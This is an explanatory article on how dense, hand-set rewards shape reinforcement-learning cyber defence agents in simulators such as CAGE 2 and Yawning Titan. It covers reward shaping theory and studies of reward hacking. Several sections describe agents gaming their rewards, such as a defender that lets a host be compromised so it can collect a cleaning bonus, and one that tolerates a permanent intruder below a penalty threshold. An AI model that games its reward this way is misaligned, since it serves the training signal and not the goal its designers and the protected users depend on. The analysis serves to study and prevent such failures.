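# How dense, engineered rewards affect the risk of reinforcement-learning cyber defence agents

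## What is a reinforcement-learning cyber defence agent, and what is it rewarded for?

A reinforcement-learning cyber defence agent is a program that has learned by trial and error to choose defensive actions on a computer network, such as scanning a machine or resetting it to a clean state. After each action, the program receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make the total reward as large as possible. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how its designer translates the goal of keeping the network safe into a reward. Most designers in this field add up many hand-set penalties and incentives. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether this produces worse and riskier defenders than a reward that plainly states the goal.

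Interest in such agents comes from the speed of attacks. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, describe intrusions that cross a network in minutes while the security team reads alerts that are mostly noise. Many organisations already automate part of the response with playbooks, which are hand-written rules that disconnect or reimage a machine when a known attack signature appears, with no person involved. According to *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), the engineering firm Frazer-Nash's account of a British defence research programme, playbooks scale badly and take little account of context. Reinforcement learning would replace the hand-written rules with learned ones. By a convention from military exercises, the defender is called the blue agent, the attacker is the red agent, and simulated ordinary users are green agents.

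### One step of network defence

Suppose an intruder controls one laptop on a small office network. The state is everything true of the network at that moment, including which machines the intruder controls, which processes are running and what the staff are doing. The defender receives only partial information about the state, called an observation. This is a short list of numbers, perhaps one bit per machine to show whether a detector has flagged it. The defender uses the observation to choose an action from a fixed list, such as "scan", "restore the laptop" or "wait". The simulator then applies the action, simulates what the attacker and users do next, and gives the defender a new observation and a reward.

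The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In the work discussed here it is usually a neural network, and training consists of changing that network's weights. A run of steps from a starting state to a stopping point is an episode. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

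G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a guide that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, gives a typical reward: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for waiting. The following example covers three steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It assumes that a restore clears the laptop before the simulator calculates the reward and that the attacker then stays quiet. Restoring at once and waiting twice gives −1 + 0.09 + 0.081, or about −0.83. Waiting three times with the laptop still compromised gives −1.9 at each step, which discounts to about −5.15. Training would therefore push the policy toward restoring. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return under these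 particular numbers, whatever the designer intended.

This set-up is called a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Network defence is a partially observable Markov decision process, because the agent sees only part of the state.

The experiments repeatedly use two training algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-networks (DQN). PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) explains it in some detail. A DQN learns to predict the return from each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Because PPO is a policy-gradient method and DQN is a value-based one, a result that holds under both is less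 likely to be specific to one algorithm. Hicks and colleagues think the field's main difficulty is how designers formulate the problem, including the reward, rather than the algorithms.

### Two simulated networks

Researchers train these agents in cyber gyms, which are network simulators where a defender's mistakes do no harm. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) counts at least 32 of them. The evidence on dense and sparse rewards comes mainly from two, Yawning Titan and CAGE 2. The evidence against dense rewards is strong in Yawning Titan, which is simple, but mixed in CAGE 2, which is much more realistic.

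*Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) introduced Yawning Titan, a deliberately abstract training environment built for the UK government. It represents a network as a graph, with nodes for machines and lines for possible connections, and leaves out operating systems, passwords and protocols. Each node has a vulnerability score, a marker for whether it is cut off from the rest, and two records of compromise, one of its true state and one of what the defender has noticed. For an ordinary attack, the simulator computes 100s²/(s + 1 − v), where s is the attacker's skill and v is the node's vulnerability, both between 0 and 1. The attack succeeds if the result is at least as large as a random number between 0 and 100. An attacker of maximum skill therefore takes a node with a vulnerability of 0 half the time and a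 node with a vulnerability of 1 every time.

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), which reports the main experiments comparing dense with sparse rewards, simplifies this further. Its networks have 2 to 50 nodes arranged in a line. The attacker enters at one fixed node and can spread only from a node it already holds. It attacks on 90% of steps, idles on the rest and never fails. The defender can scan the network or restore a node, and in an extended version it can also place a decoy. This set-up has little in common with a real office network, but a researcher can work out by hand what a perfect defender would achieve in it, which is rarely possible in bigger set-ups.

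CAGE 2 began as a public competition, the second in the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation series, and runs on a simulator named CybORG. Its makers, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, describe a 13-host company network that supports a factory in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). The user subnet has five ordinary machines. The enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own host, and the operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run. Firewalls block direct routes from the user machines to the operational ones, so the attacker has to go through the enterprise servers.

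The attacker starts each episode with root access, meaning full administrative control, on a machine called User 0, and the defender cannot evict it from there. To take over each further host, the attacker finds the machine, lists its services, exploits one of them and escalates to root. At the operational server it adds a last action, Impact, which disrupts the service. The attackers follow scripts such as B-line, which has a map of the network and takes the shortest path to the server, and Meander, which has no map and tries to take over every host in a subnet before moving on.

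The defender has several types of action. Monitor sweeps the whole network, and Analyse inspects a single host closely. Decoy sets up a fake service on a host; an attempt to exploit the host through that service fails and can reveal the attacker. Remove expels an attacker that has exploited a host, but fails if the attacker already has root access. Restore resets the host to a clean state and works even against root access, but it interrupts whoever was using the machine. Escalation to root after a successful exploit never fails in this simulator, so if the defender delays, Remove may no longer work, leaving only the more disruptive Restore.

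The agent has 145 choices at every step. It can apply any of eleven actions (Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight kinds of decoy) to any of 13 hosts, or it can choose Monitor or do nothing, neither of which needs a target. It observes 52 bits, four per host. Two record whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the host, and two record what level of access the attacker appears to have.

The original code had faults that directly affected rewards. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, that some decoys did not work as labelled, and that the defender's observations missed intrusions on certain machines. They released a corrected version and MiniCAGE, a lightweight reimplementation that runs up to about a thousand times faster when many simulations run in parallel. Bates and colleagues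 used MiniCAGE for their 2026 experiments and report that it has 145 actions. However, Emerson and colleagues report merging the decoys into one action per host, which would make the number considerably smaller.

### Dense and sparse rewards

A dense reward gives a signal at most steps, usually by adding penalties and incentives for many states and actions. The standard CAGE 2 reward is dense. It penalises the defender for every host and server where the attacker has root access, other than the permanent foothold, and for every use of Restore, with a heavy penalty for every Impact on the operational server. A sparse reward is zero except when one goal or failure condition holds. In Yawning Titan, a sparse reward might be +1 on any step when no node is compromised and 0 otherwise.

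The boundary between sparse and dense rewards is not sharp. In their 2023 paper, Bates and colleagues called the CAGE 2 reward sparse and penalty-driven, unlike video games that give points constantly, but in 2026 they classed the same reward as dense. Both descriptions are defensible, because a skilled defender in CAGE 2 holds the attacker back and sees long runs of zeros, while a beginner loses machine after machine and is penalised at nearly every step. In the later experiments, the two classes differ in how many different things the reward scores.

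Designers have good reason to prefer dense rewards, because an agent trained on them reaches a decent policy in fewer steps. A CAGE 2 defender starts training by choosing among 145 actions more or less at random. If its only penalty were for disruption of the operational server, that penalty would arrive many steps into the episode and would not show which earlier choices let the attacker through. If the penalised event were rarer, the agent might never encounter it, and every action would look equally good. Intermediate penalties remove much of this blind exploration, because the agent is penalised for the first lost machine soon after the decision that lost it. Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and Bates and colleagues warned in the same 2023 paper that badly chosen additions can distract an agent from its real objective.

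Penalties on actions can also rule out trivial strategies. A defender penalised only for compromised machines can succeed by disconnecting everything. Andrew and colleagues therefore penalised both defensive actions in their experiments, though they acknowledge that disconnecting every node is sometimes the right choice.

### Why network defence is hard to reward

Bates and colleagues point out that a network never reaches a state in which the defender has definitively won; at best, the attacker has made no progress so far. Simulators therefore stop after a fixed number of steps, commonly 100, and add up the rewards. Hicks and colleagues note that some real intruders gain access months or years before they strike, and that training on short, fixed episodes biases agents toward short-term wins.

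The defender also has to act on incomplete and ambiguous information. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained defenders on an eight-host network of virtual machines running real software, and they describe one intrusion on it. The break-in at a public web server raises that server's alert count by one, as any malformed request would. Later, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks exactly like reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a remote login that overlaps with the intruder's own. Cutting off the web server early would have stopped the attack but dropped every user connected to it, while waiting left the company's database exposed. In a simulator, the designer can calculate the reward from the true state, which is stored in the program but hidden from the agent. On a live network, nobody has access to the true state, so a reward based on the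 number of compromised machines can't be calculated reliably.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict between security and availability on a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated office workers. An outside party rated each host from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The defender was penalised by a host's confidentiality and integrity ratings for as long as an attacker controlled it, and by its availability rating for as long as the defender kept it switched off. Blocking a host's traffic to other subnets carried half the penalty of switching it off. The researchers trained two agents in a simulator, one of them with false and missing alerts mixed into its training. They compared the agents with a hand-written rule that reacts to every alert, with doing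 nothing, and with five people experienced in reading logs. There was a "guided" attacker that took a short route to one particular machine and an "exploratory" attacker that roamed the network.

| Defender | Average cost, guided attacker | Average cost, exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No action at all | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Agent trained with noisy alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Hand-written rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
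| Agent trained without noise | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

These are costs per two-hour episode with the office workers active, so lower is better. Against the guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender, because the attacker took few valuable machines and each needless shutdown added more cost than it prevented. The agent trained without noise kept attack damage lowest in that setting but still finished last, because it switched off so much in response to false alerts. The human figures come from only three people facing one attacker and two facing the other, but the gap against the exploratory attacker is wide. The ranking depends on how the ratings weigh a lost machine against a switched-off one, so it doesn't mean that an organisation should leave intruders alone. Nyberg and colleagues also caution that a single cost figure may not capture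 what users and operators need.

Unlike most control problems, network defence involves an adversary who looks for the policy's mistakes. A warehouse robot may rarely meet an arrangement of boxes that it handles badly, but a network defender faces its blind spot as often as an attacker can bring it about. Training gives little warning of this because the simulated attackers follow scripts, and agents are usually tested on their average score against those same scripts. In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, whose best entry came second in the CAGE 2 competition, tested their agents against an attack strategy absent from training. Overall performance fell, even though the new strategy was less efficient than the familiar ones. This is why Bates and colleagues worry about dense rewards in this setting in particular. If the reward steers training to a second-rate policy, the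 resulting weakness may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

### How far the field has got

Rice and colleagues, writing in November 2026, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Their statement is only about learned response policies, not all AI in network defence. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, for instance, describes a system of cooperating AI agents running in the 5G core of a large telecoms operator. The evidence that learned response policies could work comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds, because nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a network that people depend on.

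Training on a realistic copy of a network is possible but slow. Wolk and colleagues cite an attack-training project on a small virtual network in which one episode took 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a million episodes run one after another would take at least 38 years. Du and Kiekintveld cut training to three days on eight hosts by having the agent learn a model of the network and practise mostly inside that model. They say explicitly that their testbed is not a production network with real attackers and users.

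The more common route is to train an agent in a simulator and then move the finished policy to a more realistic environment, but results are uneven. Du and Kiekintveld report that in the original CybORG work, policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator. The British programme that Frazer-Nash led from 2022 to 2025 demonstrated autonomous defence on a representative military industrial control system. QinetiQ, which independently evaluated some of the programme's agents, reports in *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* that moving the best agent from the simulator to a more realistic environment exposed gaps in how the two were configured. It lists acceptance standards and teamwork with human operators among the things still missing before deployment. Nyberg and colleagues call their own approach "still far from being practical" for a real organisation,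 mainly because false alerts disrupt it so easily. The experiments on dense and sparse rewards use the simulators Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE, with attackers that follow a script.

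## When do added rewards change which policy is best?

Suppose a designer starts with a reward R that states the goal and adds a second reward F to guide learning. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it by R. Adding F is safe if the same policies are best under both R + F and R. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the standard example of an unsafe addition. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting the progress reward without reaching the goal.

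### A bonus for cleaning up

The same thing can happen in network defence. A hypothetical network has a single host, which an attacker tries to enter at every step. Guarding the host keeps it clean, but if the defender does nothing, the attacker takes the host and keeps it until the defender spends a step cleaning it. The original reward is −1 for every step that ends with the host compromised. The best policy is to guard the host at every step, which earns 0.

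Now the designer adds a bonus of 2 for cleaning a compromised host, hoping to encourage prompt repairs. A defender can leave the host unguarded for one step, which loses 1, and clean it on the next, which earns 2. Each two-step cycle earns 1, while guarding the host still earns 0. Over a 100-step episode without discounting, the cycling defender collects 50, and its host is compromised on half the steps. Cycling is the best policy under the modified reward, so a training algorithm that learns it is working correctly.

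Discounting shrinks the incentive to cycle, but cycling remains profitable for any γ above one half. The bonus arrives one step after the loss, so with γ = 0.9 it counts for 1.8 and a cycle is worth 0.8.

### Potential-based shaping

The bonus goes wrong because the defender earns something for the repair and pays nothing extra for the loss that made the repair necessary. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of addition that balances the two. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the network moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

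F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that an addition of this form leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potential function the designer chooses.

In the one-host example, let the potential be 2 when the host is clean and 0 when it is compromised, with γ = 0.9. Cleaning the host now adds 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, having it compromised adds 0 − 2 = −2, and keeping it clean adds 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. The table gives the discounted total over two steps for a host that starts clean.

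| Reward | Guard the host for two steps | Lose the host, then clean it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −1 |
| Original plus cleaning bonus of 2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Original plus potential-based reward | −0.38 | −1.38 |

The potential-based reward lowers both totals by 0.38, so guarding stays ahead by exactly 1, as it was under the original reward.

The proof is short. Over an episode, the discounted additions sum to

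[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the task continues indefinitely, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The other term depends only on the starting state, which no action can influence. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking does not change. A single step can still earn a positive addition, as cleaning does in the example, but Bahrpeyma points out that no policy can raise its total by going round a loop.

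Cyber gyms usually stop after a fixed number of steps, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and the defender's actions affect the final state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can change the best policy. In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. One is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped reward makes the first state the better choice for any γ above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero in whichever state ends the episode fixes this, because the last step then subtracts the potential the agent has built up. Without this fix, the size of the effect depends on the discount factor. After 100 steps, γᵀ is about 0.00003 if γ is 0.9, but 0.37 if γ is 0.99.

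### Additions without the guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any addition that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least one environment so, in their words, it "may yield suboptimal policies" unless one assumes more about the environment. It may still be harmless in the environment the designer cares about.

With a smaller cleaning bonus of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a cycle is worth −1 + 0.45 = −0.55, so guarding the host remains the best policy. The bonus changes the best policy only if it exceeds 1/γ, or about 1.11, although it isn't potential-based at any size. By the same reasoning, a reward that changes the best policy in Yawning Titan might not change it in CAGE 2, and vice versa.

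Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition under which two rewards share their best policies in one known environment. There must be a way to assign each state a value so that, under the new reward, every action that was best under the old reward achieves exactly that value, and every other action achieves less. What an action achieves is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This condition allows many more additions than potential-based shaping does, but checking it requires already knowing the best actions, which are what training is meant to find.

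Another option is to correct the added reward during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduced a method that, according to Bahrpeyma, uses the agent's value estimates to adjust each bonus so that actions that are worse under the original reward stay worse. The bonus can then depend on the action without changing the best policy, provided training settles on a stable policy.

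A fixed penalty on an action, such as the CAGE 2 penalty for each use of Restore, can change which policy is best. Potential-based additions don't, but they must depend only on the states before and after the step. If guarding a clean host and restoring it both leave it clean, both actions must receive the same addition, so a penalty on Restore alone isn't potential-based. The penalties also don't cancel over an episode. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training language models, includes a proof that the sum of such terms depends on the whole sequence of actions.

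Whether the penalty changes the best policy depends on its size. In the one-host example with γ = 0.9, a defender that leaves the host compromised for ever loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best policy is still to clean a compromised host if cleaning carries a penalty of 1, but to leave it compromised if the penalty is 12.

That is a distortion only if the penalty is not part of the goal. Restore interrupts people's work, so a designer may reasonably include a penalty for that disruption in R. The shaping theorem is then no objection to the penalty, but the penalty's size still has to match the actual disruption.

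Some reward changes preserve the ranking of policies without any potential function. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does so because it scales every return by the same factor. Adding a constant c to every step does so when all episodes have the same length, because every policy gains the same c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹). For a single host, +1 for each clean step and −1 for each compromised step are therefore equivalent, since they differ by 1 at every step. With two or more hosts, they are no longer equivalent, because a reward of +1 for a completely clean network is 0 whether the attacker holds one host or all of them, while a penalty per compromised host grows with the number of hosts held.

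Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. A penalty at every step would favour shorter ones.

### When the defender sees only part of the network

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, but a network defender sees only part of it. The cancellation still works because a simulator can calculate the potential from the true state, and the added rewards then sum to the same two terms regardless of what the agent observed.

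A designer can also base the potential on the agent's belief (the probabilities it assigns to the possible states given its observations so far). Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* that this also leaves the best policy unchanged. In both cases, the policy is the best for an agent with limited information, and it may perform much worse than the best policy for an agent with a full view.

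Heinonen and colleagues studied how an insect searches for the source of a smell in turbulent air, where it detects the smell only occasionally. Their potential was higher when the insect believed it was closer to the source. They warn that rewarding each detection instead would "explicitly destroy the optimality" of the search. The counterpart in network defence would be a bonus for each intrusion detected, which a defender could earn by letting more intrusions happen.

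The leftover term at the end of a fixed-length episode also appears under partial observation. According to *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024), a 2016 paper by Eck and colleagues gave the first formal analysis of this term, in a partially observed setting. Grześ notes that Eck and colleagues could guarantee an unchanged policy only as the episode length approached infinity, whereas setting the final potential to zero guarantees it for any length.

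### Three things that "bias" can mean

Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards risk "biasing agents towards suboptimal and potentially riskier solutions". "Biasing" can refer to three different failures, and each requires different evidence.

The reward may have a different best policy from the goal, as it does with a cleaning bonus of 2. More training doesn't help, because a better-trained agent cycles more reliably. In a small enough environment, a researcher can detect this failure by working out the best policy under each reward and comparing them.

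The best policy can also stay the same but become harder to learn. Suppose the designer in the one-host example gets the potential the wrong way round and gives a clean host −2. The theorem still holds, so guarding is still best. But losing the host now earns +1 immediately, while guarding it earns only 0.2 and cleaning it earns −1.8. The agent has to learn not to follow its immediate rewards. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) cautions that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

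According to Bahrpeyma, Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of values, adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to starting the table with the potentials as initial guesses. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one. Heinonen and colleagues could not match their best results without shaping on a grid with thousands of points, but found it unnecessary and even counterproductive on grids of around a hundred points. With deep networks, even shifting every potential by the same constant can affect how well they learn, although in theory it makes no difference.

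This failure can also occur with sparse rewards, often more severely, because they give the agent a signal so rarely. An agent with this problem falls well short of the best achievable return on its training reward.

A reward with added terms can also misrank agents when researchers use it as a score, even if nobody trained on it and its best policy is the right one. Suppose the harmless-looking cleaning bonus of 0.5 is used to score two imperfect defenders. The slow defender rarely loses the host but takes a long time to clean it, so the host is compromised 40% of the time. The hasty defender loses the host every other step and cleans it immediately, so the host is compromised 50% of the time. Without discounting, the original reward correctly ranks the slow defender higher, with an average of −0.4 per step against −0.5 for the hasty one. The bonus reverses this order because it raises the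 hasty defender's average to −0.25 but leaves the slow defender, which seldom cleans anything, close to −0.4.

Raw totals from different rewards are even harder to compare. A perfect defender scores 100 over 100 steps if each clean step earns +1, and 0 if the reward consists only of penalties. To avoid misranking agents, researchers have to score them all on the same measure, one that doesn't depend on the training reward. Even then, if densely rewarded agents lose more hosts, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the reward made the wrong policy best or training failed to reach the right one.

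### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is the usual name for what happens when an agent does well on the reward it trains on and badly on the real goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

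J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, π′ is better than π under one reward and worse under the other. The slow and hasty defenders are such a pair, so two rewards can be hackable even when the same policy is best under both.

Skalse and colleagues then asked when one reward can safely stand in for another, and found that in the strict sense it almost never can. Across all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Changing the policy's probabilities can shift those frequencies smoothly in every direction, so outside the two cases above, some small change will raise one sum and lower the other. The same problem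 arises when only near-optimal policies, or only policies that hardly randomise, are considered.

Potential-based shaping passes this test because it preserves the entire ranking. A dense reward with hand-set penalties will normally fail it, as will a sparse reward that leaves out part of the goal. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should clean three equally important rooms, each of which it either cleans or doesn't. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it can never increase this reward by cleaning fewer rooms overall. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. The first reward can be safe because the robot has a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such list, some simpler or otherwise different reward is unhackable, though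 finding it takes care.

They also stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, because training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often hacking happens in practice. They built nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and insulin dosing and for an Atari game, and trained agents with neural networks of various sizes on them. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, sometimes abruptly as the networks grew larger.

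Pan and colleagues class four of the nine flaws as misweighting, meaning that the reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. This is the closest match to a cyber defence reward with badly set penalties. They list only one of the four as a failure, a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too lightly. In the Atari game, however, when the reward put too little weight on smooth movement, the agent's true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.

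## How do the prices in a cyber defence reward tilt what the agent does?

In a dense reward, the ratios between the penalties determine how much of one penalised outcome the agent should accept to avoid another. The published penalty values are therefore the first place to look for misweighted penalties.

### The prices in CAGE 2

Kiely and colleagues give the CAGE 2 reward for a single step as

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − b − 10i

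Here the attacker has root access on h ordinary hosts and s servers. b is 1 if the defender used Restore on that step, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. Subtracting 1 from h exempts User 0, the foothold that the defender can't clear.

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker has root on a user machine or an operational host | 0.1 per step |
| Attacker has root on an enterprise server or the operational server | 1 per step |
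| Attacker disrupts the operational server (Impact) | 10 each time |
| Defender uses Restore on any machine | 1 each time |

Suppose a step ends with the attacker holding User 0, two other user machines and one enterprise server, and the defender has just restored another machine. The reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. If the attacker also held the operational server and disrupted it, the reward would fall by another 11. One Impact carries the same penalty as ten Restores, an enterprise server held for ten steps, or a user machine held for 100 steps, the usual length of an episode.

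*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that Restore is the only defensive action that carries a penalty. Under Kiely and colleagues' formula, an intruder without root access carries no penalty either. (*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the same four amounts but describes a penalty for any breached host.) The defender therefore loses the least reward by using Remove before the intruder escalates to root. After that, it must either take the penalty for Restore or leave the intruder in place.

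### The prices in Yawning Titan

Yawning Titan has no single official reward. Dstl, the British defence laboratory behind the simulator, lists four built-in reward functions in *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards* and invites users to write their own. Bates and colleagues reproduce the main terms of one reward from the simulator's public code. For their 2026 experiments, they derived two simpler rewards, complex dense negative (CDN) and dense negative (DN), from rewards of this kind. A dash means the reward has no such term.

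| Item | Published reward | CDN | DN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a node | −10 | – | – |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 | – | – |
| Restore a node | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability | −0.5, plus 4 × the reduction | – | – |
| Place a decoy | – | −0.25 | 0 |
| Scan the network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Compromised nodes | −1 each, but only above 30% of the network | −1 each | −1 each |

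Under the 30% threshold, the attacker can hold three nodes of a ten-node network, or 15 of a 50-node network, without any penalty to the defender. On the ten-node network, a fourth node raises the penalty from 0 to 4 per step. While the attacker holds three, doing nothing earns 0.5 and restoring a node loses 1, so waiting is better by 1.5 on that step. Restoring is worthwhile only if it helps to keep the attacker from taking a fourth node. A defender that maximises this reward may therefore tolerate a permanent intruder, whereas one told to minimise the number of compromised nodes would not. The full reward has further terms and conditions that Bates and colleagues leave out of their table, and these could weaken the effect.

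Bates and colleagues call the published values arbitrary and found no clear justification for them. They say the same of the decoy penalty they added, which they based only on the judgement that a decoy disrupts less than a Restore. The rewards they tested are also much milder than the published one, without the threshold or the heavily penalised actions. Under CDN, the penalty for restoring a node is half the penalty for one node being compromised for one step, so a Restore avoids more penalty than it incurs if the node is still clean when the simulator next calculates the reward. An excessive Restore penalty is therefore a less likely cause of poor defence under CDN than in CAGE 2.

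Other researchers have trained agents in the same simulator without scoring individual actions. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* based its reward on the ratio of compromised to uncompromised nodes, plus a bonus of 100 for lasting 500 steps without losing the whole network. The researchers removed the option of doing nothing because strengthening a node was always better, whereas doing nothing earns half a point under the published reward.

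### When does a Restore pay for itself?

In CAGE 2, restoring a user machine costs 1 and saves 0.1 for every step that the machine then stays clean. Counting only these direct penalties, the defender breaks even after ten clean steps. With a discount factor γ, the break-even number of steps n satisfies

0.1 × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) = 1

With the discount factor Bates and colleagues used, γ = 0.99, restoring a compromised machine that loses the defender 0.1 per step breaks even after about 10.5 clean steps. With γ = 0.9 it never breaks even, because the discounted savings approach the restore penalty of 1 without reaching it. A compromised enterprise server loses the defender 1 per step, so restoring it breaks even after one clean step at any discount factor.

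Few restored machines will stay clean for ten steps if the attacker tries to retake them. An attacker that already knows a machine's services usually needs one step to exploit it again and one to escalate to root. If it returns immediately and the defender does not respond, the machine is clean for two steps. Restoring a user machine then incurs a penalty of 1 and avoids penalties of 0.2, while restoring an enterprise server incurs a penalty of 1 and avoids penalties of 2. On direct penalties alone, the defender should restore servers and leave user machines to the attacker.

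This calculation undervalues user machines because the attacker needs them to reach everything else. A description of the CybORG++ code hosted on Ecosyste.ms says the B-line attacker moves from the user machines to Enterprise 0 or Enterprise 1, then to Enterprise 2 and finally to the operational server. Suppose an attacker that completes this route disrupts the server for the last 20 steps of an episode. At 11 per step, the penalty is 220. A Restore that directly saves only 0.2 must save another 0.8 to break even, which it does if it lowers the chance of this outcome by 0.8/220, or less than half a percentage point (ignoring discounting and the other penalties along the way).

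A low direct penalty on user machines doesn't by itself make the wrong policy best, because the return also includes all these later penalties. An agent that could predict them perfectly would value each user machine correctly and identify when restoring one is pointless, for example because the attacker has already moved on to an enterprise server and no longer needs it.

A partly trained agent has to learn the indirect value from experience, and the penalty for Restore is easier to learn than the benefit. The penalty comes immediately and every time, while the benefit is a slightly lower chance of a disaster many steps later, which the agent sees only through noisy episodes. PPO, the training algorithm, adds to this imbalance by giving less weight to unexpected outcomes that come long after an action. With the 2026 settings, an unexpected penalty 20 steps after an action counts for about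 29% of its size when PPO evaluates that action (0.99 × 0.95, raised to the power 20). This effect shrinks as the network learns to predict that losing a user machine leads to later penalties, because the expected loss then enters the calculation earlier. An agent that stops improving before it learns this will behave as if the direct penalties were nearly all that mattered.

### Four suspected biases

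Bates and colleagues list four features of the values in the CAGE 2 reward that could bias an agent. Anyone can confirm the values from the reward formula, but their effects on trained agents are mostly conjecture.

The penalty doesn't vary among enterprise servers or among user machines, even though some user machines are easier to attack than others. This might matter because, on the B-line route, an attacker on Enterprise 2 is one machine away from the operational server and an attacker on Enterprise 0 is two away, yet the defender's penalty is 1 per step in both cases. No experiment has varied these penalties machine by machine, so nobody knows whether making them uniform changes what agents do.

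The agent also loses 1 point for each step that an attacker holds the operational server, the same as for an enterprise server, even though the attacker can start disrupting the factory on its next move. The effect of this penalty is untested too, but it probably does little harm, because the penalty of 10 for disruption follows so soon after the server is lost that an agent should easily connect the two.

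The reward deducts only 0.1 per step for a compromised operational host, the same as for a user machine, although the host sits in the same subnet as the operational server. Bates and colleagues argue that the reward would therefore work poorly against an attacker that used these hosts as stepping stones. Their 2026 experiments can't test this because their only attacker, B-line, never touches the three operational hosts.

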